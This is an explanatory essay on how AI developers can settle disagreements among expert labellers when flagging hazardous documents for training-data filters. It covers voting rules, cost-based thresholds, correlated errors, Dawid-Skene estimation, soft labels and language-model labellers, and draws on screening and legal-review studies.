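Suppose a rule removes any document that at least one of three experts flags. Each expert flags a hazardous document with probability 0.8 and a harmless one with probability 0.1, and their errors are independent. Of a million documents, 1,000 are hazardous. All three experts miss a hazardous document with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, so the rule removes 992 of the hazardous documents. All three clear a harmless one with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, so it also removes 27.1% of the 999,000 harmless documents.

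| Rule | Hazardous documents caught | Harmless documents removed | Hazardous share of what it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 992 | 270,729 | 0.4% |
| Majority | 896 | 27,972 | 3.1% |
| Unanimity | 512 | 999 | 34% |

Requiring all three experts to flag a document misses almost half of the hazards, while accepting a flag from any one expert discards more than a quarter of the harmless documents. Even the documents that all three experts flag are mostly harmless, because harmless documents are far more common.

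Switching from majority to any-flag catches 96 more hazardous documents and removes 242,757 more harmless ones, or about 2,529 for each extra catch. The ratio is much lower in breast screening. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that a second radiologist, who did not know the first one's opinion, added 82 detected cancers and 530 false alarms among 99,013 women, or fewer than seven false alarms per extra cancer. Cancers were about seven times as common as hazards are in the example, and the radiologists raised far fewer false alarms than the three experts do.

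### Deciding by the cost of each error

Let p be the probability that a document is hazardous, given its labels. C_FP is the cost of wrongly removing a harmless document (a false positive), and C_FN is the cost of wrongly keeping a hazardous one (a false negative). Removing the document has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removal is therefore the cheaper choice when

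p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If keeping one hazardous document is as bad as losing 99 harmless ones, the developer should remove any document with more than a 1% chance of being hazardous. In the example, that means removing documents with at least two flags:

| Flags | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents | p | Remove if a miss is worse than a wrongful removal by a factor of |
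|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 999 | 34% | 2 |
| 2 | 384 | 26,973 | 1.4% | 70 |
| 1 | 96 | 242,757 | 0.04% | 2,529 |
| 0 | 8 | 728,271 | 0.001% | 91,034 |

A developer who thinks missing a hazardous document is ten times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one should remove a document only if every specialist flags it. A developer who thinks a miss is 5,000 times as bad should remove any document that at least one specialist flags.

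The right rule also depends on which documents the experts see. No developer will pay three experts to read a million web pages. If a classifier first filters the documents until one in ten is hazardous, a document flagged by only one expert has a 4.2% chance of being hazardous, instead of 0.04%. The developer with the 1% threshold should then switch from the majority rule to the any-flag rule, even though its threshold has not changed. This assumes that the experts are as accurate on the filtered documents, which is optimistic because the harmless ones that remain will look more alarming.

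Lawyers face a similar choice when they search company files for documents they must give the other side in a lawsuit. According to *An Uncommon Task* (2022), the organisers of the Legal Track, a series of research exercises on such searches, held that recall should always take priority over precision. That rule sets no limit, since handing over every file would achieve perfect recall. It is more useful to estimate, even roughly, how many irrelevant documents are worth accepting to avoid missing one relevant document.

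The formula also treats each document separately, which doesn't work for near-duplicates such as copies of one protocol on ten websites. Developers should group these pages and make one decision per group.

### When experts make the same mistakes

The calculation so far is based on the experts making independent errors, which is unrealistic for people who trained in the same few laboratories. Suppose each expert is as accurate as before, but on a randomly chosen half of the documents, all three follow a shared habit and give the same label.

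| Rule | Independent errors: caught / wrongly removed | Shared habit on half | Shared habit on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 992 / 270,729 | 896 / 185,315 | 800 / 99,900 |
| Majority | 896 / 27,972 | 848 / 63,936 | 800 / 99,900 |
| Unanimity | 512 / 999 | 656 / 50,450 | 800 / 99,900 |

If the experts always give the same label, the choice of rule makes no difference, and paying three experts gives the developer no more information than paying one. If they share a habit on half the documents, a document that all three flag has only a 1.3% chance of being hazardous, down from 34% when they judge independently. That is slightly less than the 1.4% chance when exactly two flag it, because a split shows that the experts weren't all following the habit.

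Cancer screening gives some idea of how much real experts' errors overlap, because later diagnoses reveal what they missed. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues followed up 106,093 Dutch mammograms in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009). A single radiologist caught 63.9% of the cancers. Two equally good radiologists with independent errors would have caught 87% between them, but counting every flag from either radiologist gave only 68.8%. Adding flags from two radiographers, the staff who take the images, raised this to 76.9%. Shared mistakes explain only part of the shortfall, because some cancers probably weren't visible yet and the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion.

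*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) reports 911 cancers detected between screenings in Norway, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Both radiologists had scored the mammograms of 735 of these women as normal, so no rule for settling disagreements would have helped those 735.

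A different kind of reader can find what the labellers missed. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people check chatbots' answers to medical questions for factual errors, section by section. They also asked GPT-5 to look for errors, then sent most of the disputed sections to adjudicators. Measured against the labels after adjudication, an individual annotator caught only about a fifth of the errors. GPT-5 caught 71% to 80%, depending on who adjudicated, but missed some that people found. A labelling project could likewise ask a language model, or an expert from another field, to pick out documents for review from those every labeller had cleared, and let the specialists decide.

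### Does adjudication beat a majority vote?

The best-known comparison comes from eye disease. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists independently grade 1,813 images for damage caused by diabetes. The specialists then discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. Judged against that consensus, each specialist alone had caught 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and the majority vote had caught 88%, missing 25 of 210. Discussion changed 113 of the majority's grades and raised the severity in 97 of those.

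Most of the changes were probably upward because early signs of the disease are tiny. One specialist spots a bleeding vessel, and the others see it once somebody points to it. A hazardous paragraph on page 14 of a long paper is also easy to miss, and a majority vote would count the two people who skimmed past it as evidence that it is harmless. Pointing it out helps much less when everyone has read the paragraph but disagrees about what a novice could do with it.

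Discussion also showed that some of the specialists had been judging a related condition over a wider area of the retina than the protocol specified. A vote would have settled those cases without anyone learning why the grades differed.

However, the comparison is unfair to the majority vote because the standard of truth was the consensus of the same three specialists, which the vote could match but never beat. The Norwegian data are a better test because they include what happened to the women afterwards. If either radiologist scored a mammogram above "normal", the two discussed it, and they consulted a third if they couldn't agree. They recalled 19,780 women for further tests and dismissed 30,242. Of those recalled, 3,024 had cancer, and 117 of those dismissed were diagnosed with it before their next screening.

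Discussion therefore spared about 258 women a recall for each such cancer, though another 277 dismissed women had a cancer found at the next screening. Many people would accept that trade in screening, but a developer worried about catastrophic misuse might not. Dismissed women also had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer between screenings compared with women whom neither radiologist had flagged, so even an overruled flag indicated a higher risk.

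In the Dutch programme, discussion made almost no difference. It reduced referrals from 1,473 to 1,448 and the share of cancers caught from 68.8% to 68.6%. The Dutch radiologists had flagged far fewer mammograms before discussion, and they still referred a woman if either of them wanted to afterwards. "Discussion to consensus" can evidently mean different rules, so a project should state what happens when specialists still disagree after discussion.

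Adjudicators also disagree with one another. Cecil and Freedman had two medical experts adjudicate the same 114 sections, and the experts disagreed on 19%. Pairs of fact-checkers disagreed on 33% of 203 sections. Nearly all of these sections were already in dispute, so they were harder than average, but a single adjudicator's label is clearly just another opinion.

No published study appears to compare adjudication with majority vote for labelling hazards or secret documents. The closest evidence comes from legal review. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) estimates that one subject expert's labels would reach about 65% recall and 65% precision when measured against a second expert's, and that a majority vote of three might reach about 75% on both. These figures are rough and concern relevance to a lawsuit, which is probably easier to judge than hazard.

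A language model would be a cheaper adjudicator, but it isn't a substitute for counting votes. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests judgments of how urgently patients need care, showed GPT-5.4 how physicians had split on ambiguous cases. The model chose a different answer from the physicians' most common one in 77 of the 165 cases that had one. Physicians had not agreed on these cases, so the figure can't show whether the model's answers were better than theirs.

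### Which rules do researchers use?

Most papers on language data state no rule at all. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers at major language-processing conferences and in one journal. For the 1,901 tasks published from 2022 to 2025, the results were:

| Rule for settling disagreements | Share of tasks |
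|---|---|
| None | 75.6% |
| Majority vote | 12.0% |
| Discussion to consensus | 5.5% |
| Other or mixed | 2.6% |
| Expert adjudicator | 2.2% |
| Third annotator | 1.4% |
| Disagreement kept as a soft label | 0.6% |
| Votes weighted by reliability or expertise | 0.1% |

"None" includes tasks that had only one labeller or where the team averaged the scores, so it overstates how many teams left out a rule they needed. Gemini also matched the human-checked answer for this item only about 80% of the time. Still, the share of "None" was 77.4% in 2018–2021, so reporting has hardly improved.

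About half of the tasks with a stated rule for resolving disagreement use majority vote. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes it as easy to implement and often a strong baseline against more complex methods, so it is a reasonable default for ordinary language tasks. In hazard labelling, however, one kind of error may do hundreds of times as much harm as the other, so a majority rule like the CyberDualEval team's suits a benchmark better than a filter.

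### Who appoints the adjudicator?

A developer that appoints an adjudicator after seeing the disputes can choose the outcome by choosing the person. It should appoint the adjudicator before labelling starts, and the team that wants the model to perform well in biology or security should not make the choice. The biosecurity board's critics made a similar complaint about how NIH chose the speakers for the bird flu meeting.

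It would also help to split the job between two people. A specialist in the document's field can judge what the text would let someone do. A named person at the developer can then apply the rule that weighs the loss of useful papers against avoided risk, and be accountable for the ratio it uses, because a virologist has no special authority on how many useful papers are worth losing to avoid one risk.

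*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes a good procedure for the specialist to follow. A senior blood specialist saw both annotators' answers and evidence side by side, and could choose either answer or give a third. If one annotator had abstained, the specialist checked the other's answer instead of accepting it. The team excluded questions on which the specialist also abstained. A hazard project should instead keep the equivalent documents in its reference set and mark them as undecided.

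Seeing other people's reasons can sway an adjudicator too. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts judged each section first, then read the comments and revised their judgments. Some saw an error only after a comment pointed it out, and Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive but mistaken comment could also sway an expert. Recording both judgments lets a project measure how often comments change them. A second adjudicator should also repeat a sample of the cases without seeing the first adjudicator's rulings.

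### Minority reasons and appeals

A labelling project can choose one label for the filter and still store each specialist's label, reason and deciding passage under restricted access. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists independently labelled 50 cancer cases and wrote down their reasoning, and the team kept their disagreements as data. The Norwegian results give a practical reason to keep dissenting labels, since the flags that radiologists overruled still predicted cancer. If a new trial shows that novices can do something most specialists thought too hard, the developer can search the stored reasons for specialists who thought novices could do it and review those documents first. The stored labels are also useful for training a classifier.

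The Legal Track gives some idea of how appeals work in practice. For each topic, one person defined what counted as relevant and ruled on appeals against the first reviewers' decisions. In 2009, participating teams appealed 2,970 of 47,299 decisions and won 89% of the appeals. Teams presumably picked the decisions that looked most wrong, so the first reviewers were far more accurate than the 89% suggests. Teams appealed 31% of the "relevant" decisions but only 3% of the "not relevant" ones. Appeals against a filter's decisions would probably also concentrate on the small set of documents it removed, so the developer would need to check a random sample of those it kept.

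An appeal against a hazard label would have to identify a factual mistake, a misread rule or a nearly identical document with the opposite label. A different adjudicator would hear it, and the document would stay out of the training data in the meantime. As with the government's secrecy appeals, the ruling would go into the written rules, and labellers would recheck similar documents. If the adjudicator hasn't ruled before training starts, the developer should apply the cost rule to the labels it has.

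## How can a classifier be trained on conflicting labels?

A rule such as majority vote can settle the labels only for documents that specialists have read. The classifier has to label all the others, and what it learns depends on how the developer represents the specialists' disagreements in training.

### Three ways to present a split vote

If two of three experts flag a document, the developer can train the classifier on the majority's label, on all three labels as separate examples, or on a soft label, the share of experts who flagged the document (here 2/3).

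Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. If q is the classifier's predicted probability that the document is hazardous and p is the target, the loss is

loss = −p × ln q − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

With the majority label, p is 1, and the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1. With the soft label, p is 2/3, and the loss is lowest when q is also 2/3.

| Predicted probability of hazard | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
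|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 |

Majority training therefore rewards near-certainty about a document that divided the experts, while soft-label training penalises it. Training on all three labels separately gives three times the soft-label loss, so it also pulls the prediction towards 2/3. However, it gives more weight to documents with more labels. If a project normally uses two experts and consults a third only when they disagree, the disputed documents will count one and a half times as much as the others.

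The choice between majority vote and soft labels may hardly matter when the removal threshold is 0.5, because two flags out of three put the target above the threshold under both methods and one flag puts it below. But filters can use much lower thresholds, such as the 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues chose. If one of three experts flags a document, its target is 0 under majority vote and 0.33 as a soft label. Soft labels with a low threshold therefore come close to removing anything that resembles a document flagged by a single expert.

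### Do soft labels help?

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft and majority labels on three tasks: classifying images, rating politeness, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Soft labels brought the classifiers' predictions closer to the spread of human answers, reducing a standard measure of the gap by 32% on average. Accuracy was about the same on two tasks and rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the third.

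Those datasets had between about 7 and 100 labels per item, while a hazard project might have three. If 30% of all qualified experts would flag a document, there is a 34% chance that nobody on a panel of three would flag it and a 22% chance that at least two would. In those cases, the soft label would be 0, 0.67 or 1, all far from 0.30.

Training on an item's labels one at a time may help when each item has few labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that drawing one of an item's labels at random in each pass through the data has the same expected loss as using the soft label. In their image experiments with five labels per item, random drawing predicted the full spread of human answers slightly better than a fixed soft label did. With about 50 labels per image, the two methods did equally well, and both produced far more realistic confidence than majority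 vote did.

Results are less encouraging for judgments about harm. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three people. They trained one classifier on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output for each of 106 labellers. All three classifiers were right about 80% to 83% of the time on unanimous posts but only 55% to 58% on disputed ones. The majority label was presumably counted as the right answer, so classifiers got no credit for agreeing with the minority.

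The classifiers did differ in how confident they were when wrong. On misclassified posts that had divided labellers between "hateful" and "offensive", average confidence was 0.71 for the classifier trained on majority labels, 0.65 for the one trained on soft labels and 0.50 for the one with separate outputs. This matters for a filter because it decides what to remove by comparing the classifier's score with a threshold.

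Soft labels can also make predictions worse on easy items. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports that in Arabic sexism detection, they improved the match with human labels on contested comments but worsened it on unanimous ones. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers arguments with unstated parts, reports that soft labels raised recall on the most disputed category from 0.608 to 0.706. Majority vote had tended to label those cases "none". The training method also changed in other ways, so soft labels may not account for the whole gain, but a developer who fears missed hazards more than false alarms would want a similar improvement.

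### Estimating each expert's error rates

A soft label of 2/3 means that two-thirds of the panel flagged the document, not that it has a 67% chance of being hazardous. A removal rule that weighs the consequences of mistakes has to use the chance of hazard, and estimating that chance requires knowing who flagged the document and how reliable they are.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reliability without knowing any correct answers. They were interested in patient records, where doctors may record different answers from the same patient. For yes-or-no hazard labels, their model gives each expert two rates: the probability of flagging a hazardous document and the probability of passing a harmless one. If the developer knew the true labels, it could count each expert's errors. If it knew the error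 rates, it could work out the likely labels. Since it knows neither, it alternates between them:

1. Give each document a starting probability of being hazardous, such as the share of experts who flagged it.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common hazards are and how often each expert is right.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate each document's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

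For step 2, suppose four documents have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 of being hazardous, and an expert flagged the first two. The probabilities add up to 2.0 expected hazards, and the flagged documents account for 1.5 of them, so the expert's estimated detection rate is 75%.

Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", though it can converge on a poor solution. Running it from several starting points reduces that risk.

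### One document, two probabilities

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose experts A and C flag a document, B does not, and their estimated rates are as follows.

| Expert | Flags a hazardous document | Passes a harmless document | Label for this document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | Hazardous |
| B | 0.6 | 0.95 | Harmless |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | Hazardous |

If the document is hazardous, the probability of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.252. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.019. The labels are therefore about 13 times as likely for a hazardous document as for a harmless one.

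The answer also depends on the prior, which is the share of such documents that are hazardous. With a prior of 10%, the probability of hazard is

(0.1 × 0.252) / (0.1 × 0.252 + 0.9 × 0.019) = 0.60

With a prior of 1%, it is

(0.01 × 0.252) / (0.01 × 0.252 + 0.99 × 0.019) = 0.12

The majority vote is "hazardous" in both cases. But a developer who thinks a missed hazard is five times as bad as a wrongful removal should remove any document with more than a 17% chance of being hazardous. That developer would remove this document in the first case and keep it in the second.

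The model can also favour a minority label. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example in which two labellers choose one category and a third chooses the other. The majority's category has only an 11% chance of being right, because it is rare and the two who chose it are less accurate. Biased labellers can still be useful. If an expert flags far too many documents, the model gives less weight to the flags but substantial weight to the expert's rare "harmless" labels. If an expert flags 90% of documents whether or not they are hazardous, the labels have no effect.

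It is uncertain how much the Dawid–Skene model improves on majority vote. In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), it recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often. The advantage grew to about nine to eleven points when labellers missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, as hazard labellers may do with long documents. But the model assumes that labellers make errors independently, which was true of the simulated labellers and may not be true of real experts.

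### Where the model fails

The model assumes that each document has one true label. Suppose two lenient experts and one strict expert agree on what a hundred laboratory guides would enable but not on how much risk to accept. The model will probably treat the strict expert's extra flags as false alarms, because the other two agree with each other. If two of the three were strict instead, it would probably count the documents that only the lenient expert passed as missed hazards. The result would depend on which experts the developer chose, but it would look like a measurement of their competence.

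Muhumuza and colleagues found signs of this kind of disagreement. Their labellers highlighted the words that justified each label. When two labellers disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, their highlighted words overlapped substantially in 73% of cases. They had apparently noticed the same evidence but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

Hazard may also be a matter of degree. *AGORA* (2026) points out that the Dawid–Skene model treats each grade on a scale as a separate class, which is wrong if the underlying quality is continuous. In that case, the model is not guaranteed to beat a plain average of the scores, no matter how many items it is fitted to.

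The assumption of independent errors is just as doubtful. If C had seen A's label for the example document and copied it, C's flag would add no information. The probability of hazard would then fall from 60% to 17% with the higher prior, and from 12% to 2% with the lower one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of shared errors in nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

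k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation was 0.391 on the main dataset, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes. Three experts with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The Dawid–Skene model and other standard methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which also estimates how difficult each item is. Estimating difficulty may help when experts err together because a document is hard, but not when they share a mistaken belief about novices.

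Finally, the model needs enough overlap between labellers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three informative labellers with independent errors are enough in principle, provided they are right more often than not. But if a toxin specialist and a virologist never label the same documents, the model cannot compare them. Rare hazards also leave the model with too little data. If a batch of 1,000 documents contains ten hazards, each expert's detection rate has to be estimated from those ten. Even if the project knew which they were, an expert who flagged seven of them could have a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%.

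### Keeping groups of experts apart

When experts hold different standards, the developer can model each standard separately. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, finds that the most successful ones use partial pooling, which allows for differences between labellers but also uses what they have in common. The shared information helps when each person has labelled only a few items.

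In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped labellers by how often they agreed and gave each group its own labels. Across 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, they report better results than majority voting or modelling each person. But they scored every method against majority labels, so the gains don't show that the method preserved minority views. It would also do little for a small panel, because if the same three experts label every document, the method puts each expert in a separate group.

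*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that methods for predicting individuals' labels generally work better for people who tend to agree with others. A project that models experts individually to preserve a lone dissenter's judgments may therefore capture those judgments less accurately than those of the other experts.

Even so, modelling individual labellers can be a good way to produce a soft label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted how people would label texts. The three systems that best predicted the spread of labels first predicted each person's answer and then combined the answers. On two datasets where the same four people had labelled the items and explained their choices, the leading systems used the explanations. A hazard project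 that stores its specialists' reasons could do the same. However, every person in the tests also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict a new expert's labels.

For hazard labels, defining groups by threat model would be better than inferring them from a handful of people. The classifier could separately score how much a document would help a lone novice and how much it would help an organised group. If a troubleshooting guide scored 0.7 for the novice and 0.1 for the group, the average of 0.4 would fall below a threshold of 0.5 and hide the risk that the guide would help a novice. With separate scores, the developer could remove the guide because of that risk, or decide openly that novices are not its main concern.

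### Language models as labellers

Developers who need more labels than specialists can supply often turn to language models, as Sharma and colleagues did when they screened bioRxiv preprints with GPT-4.1. They used a keyword search to narrow 52,713 preprints to 2,361, then had the model score the title and abstract of each of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. The model scored each preprint three times, with the criteria in different orders. The team flagged a preprint if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

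GPT-4.1's agreement with itself varied widely, from an alpha of 0.33 for "synthesis routes" to 0.80 for "enhanced harm potential". "Weaponisation details" scored only 0.40. The two low scores are worrying because a filter needs to recognise hazardous details. However, abstracts seldom contain such details, so the model may have had little information to judge from. Using full documents could make its labels more consistent, or less consistent by giving it more details to judge.

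As a check, the team also scored 500 biology preprints that the keyword search had rejected and 500 preprints mostly from other fields. Both sets averaged close to zero, so the models could separate virology from unrelated work, which is much easier than separating two virology papers. A more useful comparison is with a second model, gpt-oss-120b, which gave the keyword-selected preprints an average score of 0.19, against 1.16 for GPT-4.1. The team had no large-scale human validation to show which model was closer to expert judgment.

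Even high self-agreement would not have shown that the labels were accurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. Two were almost perfectly self-consistent but strongly tended to favour an answer because of its position. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models and found that the more consistent one, which repeated its exact score 97.3% of the time, agreed less well with human ratings.

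A model that labels documents consistently can repeat one expert's bias across an entire corpus. Suppose a virologist who believes that novices can't keep cell cultures alive writes the model's instructions and examples. The model may then pass nearly every guide to cell culture, and running it again will give the same labels. A human panel would probably have disagreed about some of the guides, which would have alerted the developer. The model's labels show no disagreement, and the classifier trained on them will learn the virologist's belief as a reliable pattern.

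Adding more models helps less than it seems to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that language models share training data and methods, so their errors may be related. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) at least records disagreement by combining three models' votes into five levels, reserving the highest and lowest for unanimous votes. This is better than forcing a yes or no, but Kohli's results are a reason not to treat unanimous votes as certain.

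A developer also cannot always correct a model by subtracting a fixed amount from its scores. In the study by Jin and colleagues, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores and the experts' scores shrank for the most harmful answers.

Specialists' time is better spent checking selected labels. In *RED-CT*, Farr, Manzonelli and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers on a language model's labels but replaced the least confident 10% with expert labels. These classifiers beat the language model in six of eight tests. The team first chose the least confident labels overall, but the language model was consistently wrong about one class, so the expert labels were all in that class. Taking the least confident 10% from each class worked better. A hazard project should also check a random sample of the confident labels, because a model with a fixed bias may be confident when it is wrong.

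### Disputed documents in tests and thresholds

Dropping disputed documents as probable mistakes can worsen a classifier's performance. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, used two automatic methods to remove suspected labelling errors from three Russian datasets. Performance fell on the two larger datasets, and only one method improved it on the smallest and noisiest. In a dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, 1,289 of the 1,567 labels that one method flagged belonged to the rarer "unacceptable" class. Filtering hazard labels the same way could remove many of the few hazardous examples the classifier has.

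Disputed documents belong in the test set too, with their results reported separately. Muhumuza and colleagues' classifiers were about 69% accurate overall, which hid the large gap between unanimous and disputed posts. The measure also has to suit the labels. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) explains that a standard test of confidence compares predictions with majority labels. A classifier that gives a probability of 62% to an answer chosen by 62% of people therefore looks underconfident. For disputed documents, it is better to compare the classifier's score with the share of experts who flagged them.

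Before applying the cost rule, the developer must convert the classifier's scores into probabilities of hazard. The developer can ask specialists who did not label the training data to judge a sample of documents from each score range, then use the share they judge hazardous in each range as the probability. The sample should include many disputed documents, and if their share of the sample differs from their share of the corpus, the developer should correct for the difference.

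A developer can avoid the need for probabilities by removing a fixed share of the corpus, starting with the highest-scoring documents. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of their corpus. Only the ranking matters, so the filter removes the same documents even if every score is too high by the same amount. But it also removes the same share whether hazardous documents are common or rare, and someone still has to choose that share.

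They also used documents from the top 5% to train the model to predict medical text badly, which made the removed knowledge much harder to restore than filtering alone did. Mistaken labels could do more damage in this training than in ordinary filtering, because the model would learn to be bad at something useful instead of just not learning it. A developer could use this training only on documents that every specialist had flagged, and filter out the disputed ones without training on them.
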